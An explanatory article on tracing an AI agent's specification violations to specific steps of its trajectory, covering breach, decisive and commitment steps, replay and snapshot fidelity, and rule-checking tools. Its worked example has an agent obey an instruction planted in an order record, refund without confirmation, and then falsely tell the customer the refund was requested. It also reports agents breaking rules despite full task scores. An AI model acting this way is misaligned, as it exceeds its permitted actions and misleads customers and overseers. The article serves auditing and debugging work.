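# Attributing a model specification violation to a step of an agent trajectory

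## What is asked when a violation is traced to a step

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it writes a message or calls a tool (a search, a payment, a database query), then receives the result and continues. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and agents sometimes violate them. When this happens forty steps into a run, knowing only that the agent broke a rule is of little use. Somebody has to work out where the run went wrong, and whether the fault lay with the model, the material it read or the person instructing it. Most research on this problem comes from debugging, where the aim is to find out why an agent failed its task. Applying that research to violations takes care because "the responsible step" has at least three meanings, which can refer to different steps in the same run.

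### Specifications, clauses, trajectories and steps

A *model specification* is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec and introduced the version of 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for, and according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully live up to it.

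The Model Spec also ranks the people who may instruct the model. OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits. Developers, the businesses that build products on the model, give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits developers set. Because of this ranking, an agent can violate the Model Spec by breaking a developer's rule. For example, suppose a shop runs a support agent on an OpenAI model and forbids something that the Model Spec allows developers to forbid. If the agent does it anyway, it violates both the shop's rule and the Model Spec.

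A *clause* is one requirement of a specification that can be checked against behaviour. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Model Spec about a business trip to London. Before booking, the model must propose definite limits to the user, including a $4,000 budget and twenty-four hours to finish, and it must never exceed them, even when doing so would serve the user's interests. "Spend no more than $4,000" is a clause because an investigator can add up the bookings. The underlying idea predates the October text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the September 2025 version added the principle that an agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs.

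Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a written set of principles for guiding model behaviour. Dividing it into clauses that can be checked probably takes more work. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. To check whether a run was honest, an investigator must first write down what honesty required in that setting, for instance that no message to a customer may contradict the order record. Another investigator might write a different clause, and the two could then disagree about the responsible step for that reason alone.

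The investigator also has to establish which version of the specification applies before asking anything else. The October update moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which nobody in a conversation can override, to the user level, where the user can. In principle, an agent whose user had waived reports of side effects could have been in violation in September and compliant in November on an identical transcript, although thezvi also relays a doubt that the move changes much in practice.

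A *trajectory* is the full record, in order, of the messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one agent run. For the London trip, it would start with the user's request, include every fare search and booking, and end with the final itinerary. A *step* is one model output and the tool result or reply that follows it, such as a booking call and the airline's response.

The notation adapts that of Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*. Before step $k$ the agent is in a state $s_k$, which is everything the next output depends on: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the available tools and the whole message history. The model then produces an output $a_k$. A language model can produce different text from the same context, so $a_k$ is a random draw from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. The environment returns a result $o_k$. A run of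 $n$ steps is

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_n, o_n), \qquad y = Y(\tau),$$

where the outcome $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 that a function $Y$ assigns to the whole run. Let $y = 1$ mean that the run broke the clause in question and $y = 0$ that it did not. Each state contains all the earlier outputs and results, so whatever the model writes at step 2 is part of what it reads at step 3.

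### A refund without confirmation

A shop's support agent must not refund an order without the customer's confirmation. A customer complains that a parcel is late, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | Model output $a_k$ | Result $o_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | The order record, which includes a note: refunds have prior approval and need no confirmation |
| 2 | Writes a plan to refund the order | None |
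| 3 | Calls the refund tool | The tool reports success |
| 4 | Writes to the customer that it has made the refund at their request | End of the run |

The agent never asked the customer anything. The customer had complained and may have been glad of the money, but the complaint does not count as confirmation.

This case resembles one of Shah's, in which a support agent issues a refund after reading an instruction planted in the customer's message. Here the instruction is in the order record instead, which makes it harder to say who was at fault. A later section discusses whether text in a tool result carries any authority. Shah's main observation is that the call to the refund tool follows mechanically from a decision made one step earlier, and that is true here too.

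### Breach, decision and commitment

The *breach step* is the first step at which the run violates the clause as written, regardless of what caused the violation. The clause forbids refunding without confirmation and the agent refunds at step 3, so the breach step is step 3. The step where the agent planned the refund is not the breach step, because there would have been no violation if the agent had then stopped to ask the customer.

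The *decisive step* is the earliest step whose correction alone would have prevented the violation. Suppose the plan at step 2 had been to ask the customer whether they wanted a refund. The agent would have asked, and the customer would have confirmed any refund that followed. Correcting step 3 would also have prevented the violation, but step 2 comes earlier, so step 2 is the decisive step, even though the violation occurred at step 3 and the plan itself broke no clause.

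A correction has to replace a wrong output with a right one, so step 1 is not decisive, even though the agent would never have seen the note if it hadn't looked up the order. Looking up a late order is what a support agent ought to do, and the problem at step 1 was the note in $o_1$, which the model did not write. If removing a correct action counted as a correction, the opening move of almost any run would be decisive, and the term would be useless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses similar vocabulary. Its Who&When dataset links failures in the logs of 127 multi-agent systems (several language-model agents working together) to particular agents and "decisive error steps".

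The *commitment step* is the latest step at which deciding again could still have prevented the violation. Deciding again means drawing $a_k$ afresh from the same model in the same state and letting the run continue, so it can prevent the violation only if the model has some real tendency to do better. A correction, by contrast, replaces a bad output with a good one, whether or not the model would ever have produced it. Shah makes the commitment step measurable by redrawing each step many times and taking the latest step at which the confidence interval for the change in outcome still excludes zero.

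The transcript alone is not enough to locate the refund run's commitment step. By step 3 the plan is already part of $s_3$. If the model always makes the call once its own plan is in the context, redrawing step 3 changes nothing, and step 2 was the last chance to avoid the violation. If it sometimes stops to ask the customer instead, step 3 was still a chance to avoid it. If the model obeys such notes every time, from every state in the run, the run has a decisive step but no commitment step, because no redraw comes out differently. The violation would then reflect the model's consistent behavior rather than an unlucky draw.

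An auditor checking whether a deployment followed its specification wants to find the breach step. The auditor needs to identify an act, name the clause it broke, and have another reader of the same record agree. This doesn't require a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The decisive step is more useful for a repair. An engineer who learns only that the breach was at step 3 will probably put a guard on the refund tool. The guard would block this violation, but the agent would still follow instructions in customer-record notes, and the next note might concern a delivery address or a discount code. An engineer who looks at step 2 would find the note in $s_2$.

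The commitment step is the natural choice for a training signal. To train a model out of a behaviour using its own runs, a developer needs a state from which the model sometimes breaks the clause and sometimes keeps it, so that there is a better output to reward and a worse one to penalise. The commitment step is the latest state from which redraws still give both outcomes, so the fewest later steps add noise to the comparison. The decisive step still has some value in training, because a developer can show the model a corrected output that it would not have written by itself. Penalising the breach step by default looks riskier, because the model might just learn to avoid the refund tool.

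### How a violation differs from a failed task

If the customer wanted the money back, the shop's database ends up as it should, so the refund run may well count as a success.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) work through such a case in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and uses language models to grade the trajectory against them. The run came from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores the final database state and the agent's final communication. A customer with seven flight reservations suspected that some were mistakes. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the conflicting reservations, cancelled the two she chose and earned the full reward of 1.0.

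AgentPex gave the same run 85 out of 100. It flagged four subjective or overly polite remarks, and four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, which its instructions forbade. It also flagged that the agent did not fetch the reservations again to confirm that the cancellations had gone through.

These offences are minor, and they are somewhat limited evidence about specifications. The rules came from a system prompt, not a developer's published document, so they would bear on something like the Model Spec only through the authority it gives to developers. The missing re-check is weaker evidence still, because it departed from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task, and it counts as a violation only if one accepts a prediction as a requirement. Even so, the agent broke explicit rules and still received a perfect task score.

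An agent can also fail its task while following the specification. In another of the Model Spec's examples, as Clubic describes it, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means. The airline's customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it did not get the fee waived and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

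One run can also break several clauses at different steps. At step 4 of the refund run, the agent falsely says that the customer requested the refund. Honesty is one of the Model Spec's five values, and for a clause against false statements to customers, the breach step is step 4. The decisive step is again step 2, because if the agent had asked first, any refund that followed would have been at the customer's request and the message would have been true. Correcting step 2 would remove both violations, but an audit should still count two. It therefore makes little sense to call a step responsible without naming the clause.

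Some clauses require an act, and an agent violates them by omission. Suppose a rule did require the airline agent to verify each cancellation. The agent would not have violated it at the step right after cancelling, nor necessarily at the one after that. The violation becomes definite only when the run ends or the agent can no longer comply, and no single output constitutes it. The refund violation could equally be described as an omission, the agent's failure to ask a question. It is placed at the refund call because the shop worded its rule as a prohibition.

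### Why the outcome function has to change

A method for failed tasks estimates how much each step contributed to a $Y$ that measures task failure. If the customer in the refund run would have said yes when asked, redrawing step 2 leads the agent either to refund outright or to ask, receive a yes and then refund. A scorer that checks the final database gives both continuations the same score, so the measured effect of step 2 is zero, even though step 2 determined whether the agent would break the rule.

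In the airline-fee case, the result would be misleading, not just empty. Suppose the agent could have gotten the fee waived by falsely claiming a bereavement. The step where it declined to make that claim would then have caused the agent to fail the task, and a task-failure method would report that step to the engineer as the error to fix.

The replacement is a separate function for each clause $c$:

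$$Y_c(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run } \tau \text{ breaks clause } c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The outcome function $Y_c$ has to examine the whole trajectory, because a missing confirmation may not show up in the final database. For the refund clause, it could search for a refund call with no earlier confirmation from the customer. Shah prefers rule-based outcome functions for any result people are meant to trust, since a language model judge adds noise. Some clauses cannot be checked with a simple rule, though. The false statement at step 4, for example, is hard to catch without reading it. An aggregate score such as AgentPex's 85 would be a poor substitute for $Y_c$, because the fifteen missing points reflect nine separate findings and no single step is responsible for them.

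Existing labels do not transfer either. The annotations in Who&When link steps to the failure of a task, so they do not cover a run that succeeded at its task but broke a rule. Shah's method is easier to adapt because the user supplies $Y$, and two of the failures Shah has in mind, an improper refund and a data leak, are already closer to violations than to failed tasks.

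## Recording a run so that it can be restored

An auditor can find the refund run's breach step in an ordinary log, because the refund call is there to read. Finding the commitment step takes more. Someone has to put the agent back at step 2 or step 3 and let it decide again, and for that they need a *saved state*: everything required to continue the run from that step. At step $k$ it has three parts,

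$$x_k = (s_k, e_k, p_k).$$

The context $s_k$ is what the model reads. The environment $e_k$ is the files, databases and accounts that its tools act on. The process state $p_k$ is the state of the programs running around the model, including open connections, values held in memory and the position of every random-number generator. This division roughly follows *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). The outcome of that paper's experiment depended on a part of $p_k$ that a snapshot had left out.

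### What to save at each step

The context has to be the exact text the model received, after the surrounding software had assembled it. A log of the conversation alone would omit the shop's system prompt, which contains the rule the agent broke, and the tool descriptions (schemas). If the refund tool's schema had included a note that the shop collects confirmations separately, the plan at step 2 would look much less like the model's mistake.

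The record must also include the model's identity and sampling settings. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a study that sent repeated requests to several commercial models, gives a compact example that lists the model name requested, the name returned, the server address and any extra parameters sent. The researchers sent no temperature or random seed, and they recorded the providers' defaults as unknown. The record still doesn't show which version of one model answered, because they requested "mistral-large-latest" and the server returned the same name.

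The environment takes up more space, and the recorded states of its parts have to come from the same moment. Some coding agents return to an earlier step by resetting the project's files with the version-control program Git. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster checkpointing system, points out that this undoes the file edits but doesn't restore the state of the programs the agent had started. Restoring only the programs leaves their memory referring to files that have since changed.

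The record needs to include the clock time because some tools depend on it. For example, login tokens expire and refund windows close. The record also needs the position each random stream had reached, because some tools fail at random or issue random codes. Saving only the seed, the number that starts a stream, is not enough because it would restart the stream from the beginning.

Routine recording adds little overhead. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that saves the input, output, model version and sampling parameters each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. On six small test incidents, it added a median of 23 microseconds per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage, though a long run with a large context would take more space. Because the recorder captures only what passes in and out of each call, it misses hidden state, such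 as a clock or database that a tool reads.

### What attribution loses without the inputs

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the inputs matter. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one single coding agent. A proxy between each system and its language model logged every request and response, along with any tool activity visible to it. Three experienced developers then read the full records and labelled the component and the step responsible for each failure.

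Automated attributors analyzed the same runs with access to different information. The best method that only read transcripts was a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps.

| What the attributor saw | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (task, prompts, tools, system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

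Chen and colleagues report a relative improvement of "up to 76.5%" at the step level, but even with the full record the attributor named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Letting it re-run the system from its candidate steps raised step accuracy only to 33%. A stronger model would probably do better at every level, but it could not recover information that nobody logged. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

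TraceElephant's setting differs from specification violations in two ways. Its labels mark the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Chen and colleagues call this step decisive, but it corresponds to the commitment step. Its runs are also failed tasks, for which the loss from missing inputs may be smaller than for violations, where the clause itself often sits in the system prompt and whatever led the agent astray may sit in a tool result. An outputs-only log of the refund run would show an agent that looked up an order and then planned a refund for no visible reason.

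### Three ways back to a step

**Restoring a snapshot** means copying $e_k$ and $p_k$ during the run and loading the copy later. *DeltaBox* lists existing methods that take from about 10 milliseconds for a file-system snapshot to 2 seconds for a whole virtual machine. A copy can be incomplete without anyone noticing. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps for testing agents, the running program kept using databases it had cached in memory and raised no error. They found the problem only because they compared a fingerprint of the restored state with that of the original.

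**Re-executing the prefix** means starting in a fresh environment and running the recorded actions again up to step $k$, without calling the model. This works on old logs that have no snapshots, if the environment responds as it did before. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this on all 71 failed runs in an old AppWorld collection. They counted a replay as faithful if the printed output, the database changes and the benchmark's verdict all matched the original in two attempts. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed, and 68 passed when they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

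Most of the 26 extra runs differed only in printed text, because login tokens had different expiry times. Comparing only database changes and the verdict gave counts of 66 and 70. An auditor who cares only about the final database can ignore such text, but an investigator who plans to run the model again from the restored state can't, because the text is part of $s_k$ and the model might react to it.

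Resetting the generator is not a safe default either. In one run, both reconstructions passed every check and their databases held the same rows. Liu and Lu then executed a short program in each that logged out and tried to change a playlist using the run's first login token. With the generator reset, all the logins had produced the same token, so logging out revoked it and the server refused the change. With the declared settings, the logins had produced 20 different tokens, so the first was still valid and the change went through. This is one case with a purpose-built program, but an investigation may depend on whether an agent's unauthorised write succeeds.

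**Serving recorded results** means answering the agent's calls from the log without running the tools. Chawla and Koul's software can replay a whole run this way, or serve some calls from the log and execute the rest. It stops if the agent makes more or fewer calls of a given kind than the log contains, but it doesn't detect calls made in a different order. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in multi-agent systems, uses a stricter check that stops the replay unless each request matches the log in position and content. The study replayed 1,608 prefixes, all of them exactly.

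The log only contains responses to requests the agent made in the original run. To redraw step 2 of the refund run, an investigator can serve the order record logged at step 1. If the agent then asks for the customer's earlier orders, the log has no response, and a live environment in the state $e_2$ has to supply one. For this reason, *Repair or Resample?* excludes external state from its check.

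Whichever method they use, investigators should check that the restored state matches the original, not only that the instructions for reaching it match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticize Min and colleagues for omitting this check. Min and colleagues rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points, but checked only a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the commands to be re-executed. Identical commands can produce different states, and nobody measured whether these did. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, describes a better rule. The model's developers accept a replay only when fingerprints of the state match, and they set mismatched runs aside instead of scoring them.

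### Why a hosted model does not repeat itself

All of this restores the model's surroundings, but the model's output can also vary. *Temperature* controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same context should give the same output, but on hosted models it often doesn't.

The same request can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order affects the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes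 out as 0.1. The discrepancies inside a model are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Later tokens are then generated from different contexts, so the outputs diverge.

Thinking Machines sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of those routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software, so a provider can make outputs repeatable if it accepts slower generation.

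An outside investigator usually can't make that choice, and sometimes can't even set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family do not support that parameter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1.0, and none of the four comparable pairs of outputs matched, whereas all 34 pairs matched on a serving setup they controlled. The hosted sample is very small, and they could not rule out that the service had discarded the seed.

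Running the model privately doesn't remove every difference. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results in memory, called the KV cache. When an investigator resumes from a transcript, the model recomputes those results in one pass. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) compared continuing from the original cache with continuing from a recomputed one, using a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 exam questions. In the 16-bit arithmetic tested, 166 of the 200 continuations differed even though the preceding tokens were identical, and 20 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 32-bit arithmetic, from the same starting texts, none differed. Each procedure gave the same result every time it was repeated, so an investigator who tested only repeatability would have missed the problem.

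### Exact replay and replay in distribution

In *exact replay*, the restored run reproduces the reference run output for output, given the same random draws. A weaker standard is that replay be equal *in distribution*: single continuations may differ, but each outcome is as probable as it was in the original state. For a clause $c$ this means

$$P(Y_c = 1 \mid \text{restored } x_k) = P(Y_c = 1 \mid \text{original } x_k).$$

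Lorup's results differ on the two standards. Exact replay clearly failed, because most continuations changed, but average accuracy differed by only one percentage point. The 95% interval ran from −3.5 to +5.5, so the sample of 200 questions was too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

The weaker, distributional standard is enough for locating a commitment step, because redrawing a step is random and the investigator wants to know how often the agent issues a refund from there. Exact replay is necessary for claims about one particular course of events, such as whether this refund would have gone through if the agent had worded its plan differently and the same tool failures had occurred. Shah uses the distributional standard for this reason, and recommends reporting how often replayed actions match the recorded ones instead of assuming that they do.

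Even the weaker standard needs some care at the steps that matter most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation significantly affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. A step where the agent might either refund or ask is likely to contain tokens with probabilities in that range.

### Identical snapshots that led to a different run

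Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that looks perfect replays exactly. They wrote snapshot software for AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for tool-using agents, and chose 24 states, taken one third and two thirds of the way through tasks of two sizes in each of six domains. A fixed script that knew the correct answers made the tool calls instead of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. Tool calls failed at random at a rate of 0.05 or 0.20, and the script retried them.

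They restored five copies of each state, all with identical hashes, in processes started with the same seed as the live run, and let the copies continue.

| Comparison | States that diverged, failure rate 0.05 | States that diverged, failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies against the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Copies with the random stream's position restored, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
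| Re-executed prefix against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grade, in any condition | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The tool failures came from a random stream shared by the whole program. The live run had used part of that stream by the time it reached the saved point, but every restored copy started again from the beginning. The five copies therefore produced the same wrong sequence of failures, which matched the live run's hardly better than chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that two unrelated sequences would diverge in about 0.45 and 0.84 of states, and the observed values were 0.38 and 0.83. Re-executing the prefix avoided the problem because it made the same random draws as the original run.

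The final grade was the same in both runs because the script kept retrying its calls until they succeeded. Even so, two runs with the same grade could differ in whether they violate a clause that forbids submitting a payment twice, or one that requires the agent to report a failed payment.

The experiment didn't include a language model, so it can't show whether one would have behaved differently after the altered failures. The 24 states are also a designed set of combinations, not a sample of real incidents, so the 9 and the 20 don't estimate how often snapshots go wrong in general. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also disclose that they made the one-seed-per-state version their main result after seeing the data. Using the benchmark's single fixed seed gave worse results, at 18 and 24 of 24. The experiment still supports the narrow but important conclusion that agreement among copies is no evidence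 that they agree with the original.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by restoring an earlier state should report a *replay certificate*, a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. For exact replay over $m$ tested states it is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{restored run } i \text{ matches its reference run}\right].$$

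The incomplete snapshots would score 15/24 and 4/24, and the repaired ones 24/24. The investigator sets the required rate in advance. The reference must be a separate execution, either live or rebuilt from the prefix, and the restored run must continue with its history unedited. For replay in distribution, the certificate instead compares repeated continuations of the reference and restored runs on a named measure, such as how often the clause is broken. The difference must stay within a margin also set in advance.

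The investigator should also test whether the comparison can detect a difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in saved states, and their hash check caught 45 of 45 alterations. This test can't reveal anything missing from the snapshot, so the separate reference run is still needed.

A certificate covers only the behaviour that the test exercised. One obtained with a script that looks up orders would provide little evidence about the refund tool. A small test can also miss divergence. Even 24 matches out of 24 randomly sampled states would be compatible with a true divergence rate of up to 14%. The idea is still a proposal that Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied to a model-driven agent. They found no earlier attribution method, including Shah's, that reports such a measurement.

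In a real incident, the original run happened only once, so there is no set of live continuations to compare with the restored ones. An investigator would have to validate the method on fresh runs in the same system and then assume that it worked equally well on the original run.

### When replay is impossible

The model may be unavailable because its developer has retired it or refuses outsiders access. An investigator can still rerun the tools using the model's recorded outputs. Liu and Lu replayed runs from an agent using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o without making new model calls. Such a replay is enough to re-check the breach step, but not to locate a commitment step, which requires drawing a new $a_k$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. Redrawing from a successor model would measure the successor's tendency to break the clause, which might be quite different from the original model's.

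An incomplete transcript causes a similar problem even when the model is available. Chen and colleagues re-ran the original system to fill in the missing inputs of one Who&When case, but the inputs they got, though plausible, belonged to a new run. Privacy protection can also make a record incomplete. Chawla and Koul remove secrets and volatile fields before storing anything. This is sensible, but if the model's decision depended on a customer's name or account number, the stored context lacks information that affected the decision.

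Finally, some tools have irreversible effects. Re-executing the refund run against the real payment system would refund the customer again. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations, and Chawla and Koul advise directing destructive calls to a sandbox, an isolated copy where they do no harm. An investigator can often build a sandbox for a database, but simulating the customer is much harder because no log contains the customer's answer to a question the agent never asked.

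## Finding the step at which a clause is broken

An investigator with a complete record can look for the breach step without running the model again. The method depends on the kind of clause. For example, an agent that issues a banned refund does so at a specific step in the transcript, but when an agent never sends a required receipt, there is no obvious step to identify as the breach.

### Five kinds of clause

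Write $\tau_{1:k}$ for the run up to and including step $k$. For most clauses, the breach step is

$$b_c = \min\{k : \text{every possible continuation of } \tau_{1:k} \text{ breaks clause } c\}.$$

A clause is broken at the first step after which nothing the agent does can bring the run back into compliance. The position of that step depends on the kind of clause.

| Kind of clause | Breach step | Example |
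|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The step that takes it | The agent refunds a final-sale item |
| Required earlier action | The step that goes ahead without it | The agent refunds before the customer confirms |
| Duty left undone | The last step at which the agent could have done it | The agent closes the conversation without sending a receipt |
| False statement | The step that makes it | The agent claims that the customer requested the refund |
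| Pattern over many turns | The step that crosses a stated threshold, or no single step | The agent's bookings add up to more than $4,000 |

**Forbidden actions** are the easiest violations to locate, but the log may show nothing unusual when they happen. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which studies automatic checks on tool calls, describes an airline tool that confirms a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. The call returns no error, so searching the log for errors would miss the breach. A stricter tool would reject the call, and the attempt would then be a breach only if the clause forbids trying to cancel as well as cancelling.

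**Missing earlier actions** can be common even in runs that succeed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined only tasks the agent had passed and counted calls that changed a customer's record without a look-up that the policy required first. For a plain tool-using agent, 25.4% of the successful changes in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail lacked at least one required look-up. Software derived the list of required look-ups from the policies, so the figures depend on that list's accuracy. If the list is right, the agent made each counted call too early.

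An agent that never performs a required action breaks the clause at its last opportunity to perform it. If the agent must send a receipt during the conversation but closes the conversation at step 9 without sending one, the breach is at step 9, because it could still have complied at step 8. If an external step limit ended the run, the last step doesn't reflect a decision to stop, so the investigator should record who or what ended the run.

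**Patterns** are the hardest to place. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole violates the policy. Running totals are one example. If an agent on the London trip makes six bookings of $700 each, the sixth is the breach step because it takes the total to $4,200. All six cost the same, though, so its position is little help in identifying which booking was unwise. A clause against gradually wearing down a customer's objections has no threshold, so the investigator should report the range of turns instead of picking one.

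Both breaches in the refund run fit this scheme. The confirmation clause requires an action before the refund, so the agent breaks it at step 3. Rewording the clause as a ban on unconfirmed refunds gives the same step. The other breach is a false statement in the message at step 4, where only the words "at their request" are false.

### Deterministic checks over tool calls

When a clause refers only to tools, their arguments and their order, an ordinary program can find the breach step and will return the same answer every time. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each call as a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. They write rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order. One of their examples is

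$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite}),$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at that point or later". Every search must eventually lead to a citation. The program can check some rules before each call and block a call that would break one. It can't do that with the citation rule, because until the run ends the agent might still cite something. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules of this kind until the run is over.

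A program can check the refund rule before each call, because the first unconfirmed refund breaks it immediately. In the refund run, the customer sends no message after the opening complaint, so the program can find the breach from the order of events alone. If the customer had written "whatever you think is best" before step 3, someone would have to decide whether that counted as confirmation.

Elkoussy and Perez also check whether the run supports the final answer, by requiring every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. In their example, two runs of a coding agent give the same correct answer. The first run passes because the agent searched and read the files, and the second fails because it looked nothing up. This check would probably miss the falsehood in the refund run, because the message is false about who asked for the refund, while any order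 number or amount in it would match the order record.

In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, a rule allows an agent only to fetch a product directly from a catalogue. An agent that searches the catalogue first breaks the rule, even if it returns the correct description. The owner of the workflow decides whether the rule should be this strict. A published model specification rarely settles such details, so an investigator who turns one of its clauses into a program should write down the choices they make.

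A check that reports no breach may have had nothing to test. In one run in *PROBE* (2026), an auditing model kept asking an airline agent to book for eight passengers, but the agent never called the booking tool. The check on the passenger limit had no booking call to test, so the lack of a reported breach was not evidence that the agent would have respected the limit.

The record may also lack the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded attacks on agents and concluded that the value of such checks depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study cases where the agent could not see the facts that made its action a violation, such as a customer attribute or something from earlier in the session. They reviewed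 all 600 runs by hand and changed 32 of the labels that came with the test cases. A test designed to provoke a violation doesn't always produce one, so investigators have to label each run themselves rather than rely on the test's label.

### AgentPex, from rules to a score

Many clauses concern the content of a message, so checking them requires reading it. AgentPex uses language models to do this. It first converts each trajectory to a standard form, with the system prompt, tool descriptions and messages in order. A model then extracts rules from the prompt and tool descriptions. It is instructed to extract only rules the text states explicitly, and to return nothing if there are none.

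The rules fall into four groups:

- **Output rules** restrict what the agent writes, such as a ban on subjective comments.
- **Transition rules** govern the order and combination of actions.
- **Forbidden edges** are pairs of tool calls that must not follow one another.
- **Argument rules** limit the values the agent may pass to a tool.

For the airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. It also predicts a plan and a final state from the user's request.

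Seven evaluators then compare the run with this material. There is one for each group of rules, one for the plan, one for the final state, and one that checks whether tool arguments came from the conversation. A typical evaluator makes a checklist, looks for evidence in the trajectory, counts violations and gives a score from 0 to 100. AgentPex then takes a weighted average $A$ of all the scores, giving each evaluator a weight of 3, 2 or 1 depending on its importance. If $m$ is the lowest score from any critical evaluator, the total is

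$$S = \min(A, m).$$

A low score from one critical evaluator therefore limits the total, however well the run does elsewhere.

The airline run that earned full marks from τ²-bench got its total score of 85 in this way. The output evaluator, which is critical, gave the run 85 because of subjective or overly polite remarks, and that became the total. The other findings did not lower it further, including the skipped re-check of the cancellations, which could matter more to a customer.

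The individual findings are more useful for attribution. The agent broke the rule against combining text with a tool call at the first of the four messages that did so. If skipping the re-check counted as a breach, the breach step would be the last step at which the agent could have re-checked.

Sharma and colleagues found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect task reward. Across all 140 Claude runs, 449 of the 723 recorded violations broke the same rule, by combining text with a tool call in one message. Another model, o4-mini, never did this, but seven times it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. Those seven violations are the same kind as the refund without confirmation, and an auditor would care more about them than about the combined messages.

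There is limited evidence that the findings are accurate. Human annotators checked 15 results from the output evaluator and agreed with all 13 violations it had reported. The other two were runs it had passed, far too few to show how many violations it misses. The annotators also checked one extracted rule from each of ten sets. Nine were faithful to the prompt, and the tenth had lost a condition, which can cause false reports of violations. For example, if a shop requires confirmation only for refunds above $50 and the extracted rule omits the amount, every small refund made without confirmation will look like a violation. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether a reported violation pointed to the right step.

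### Scoring a run one turn at a time

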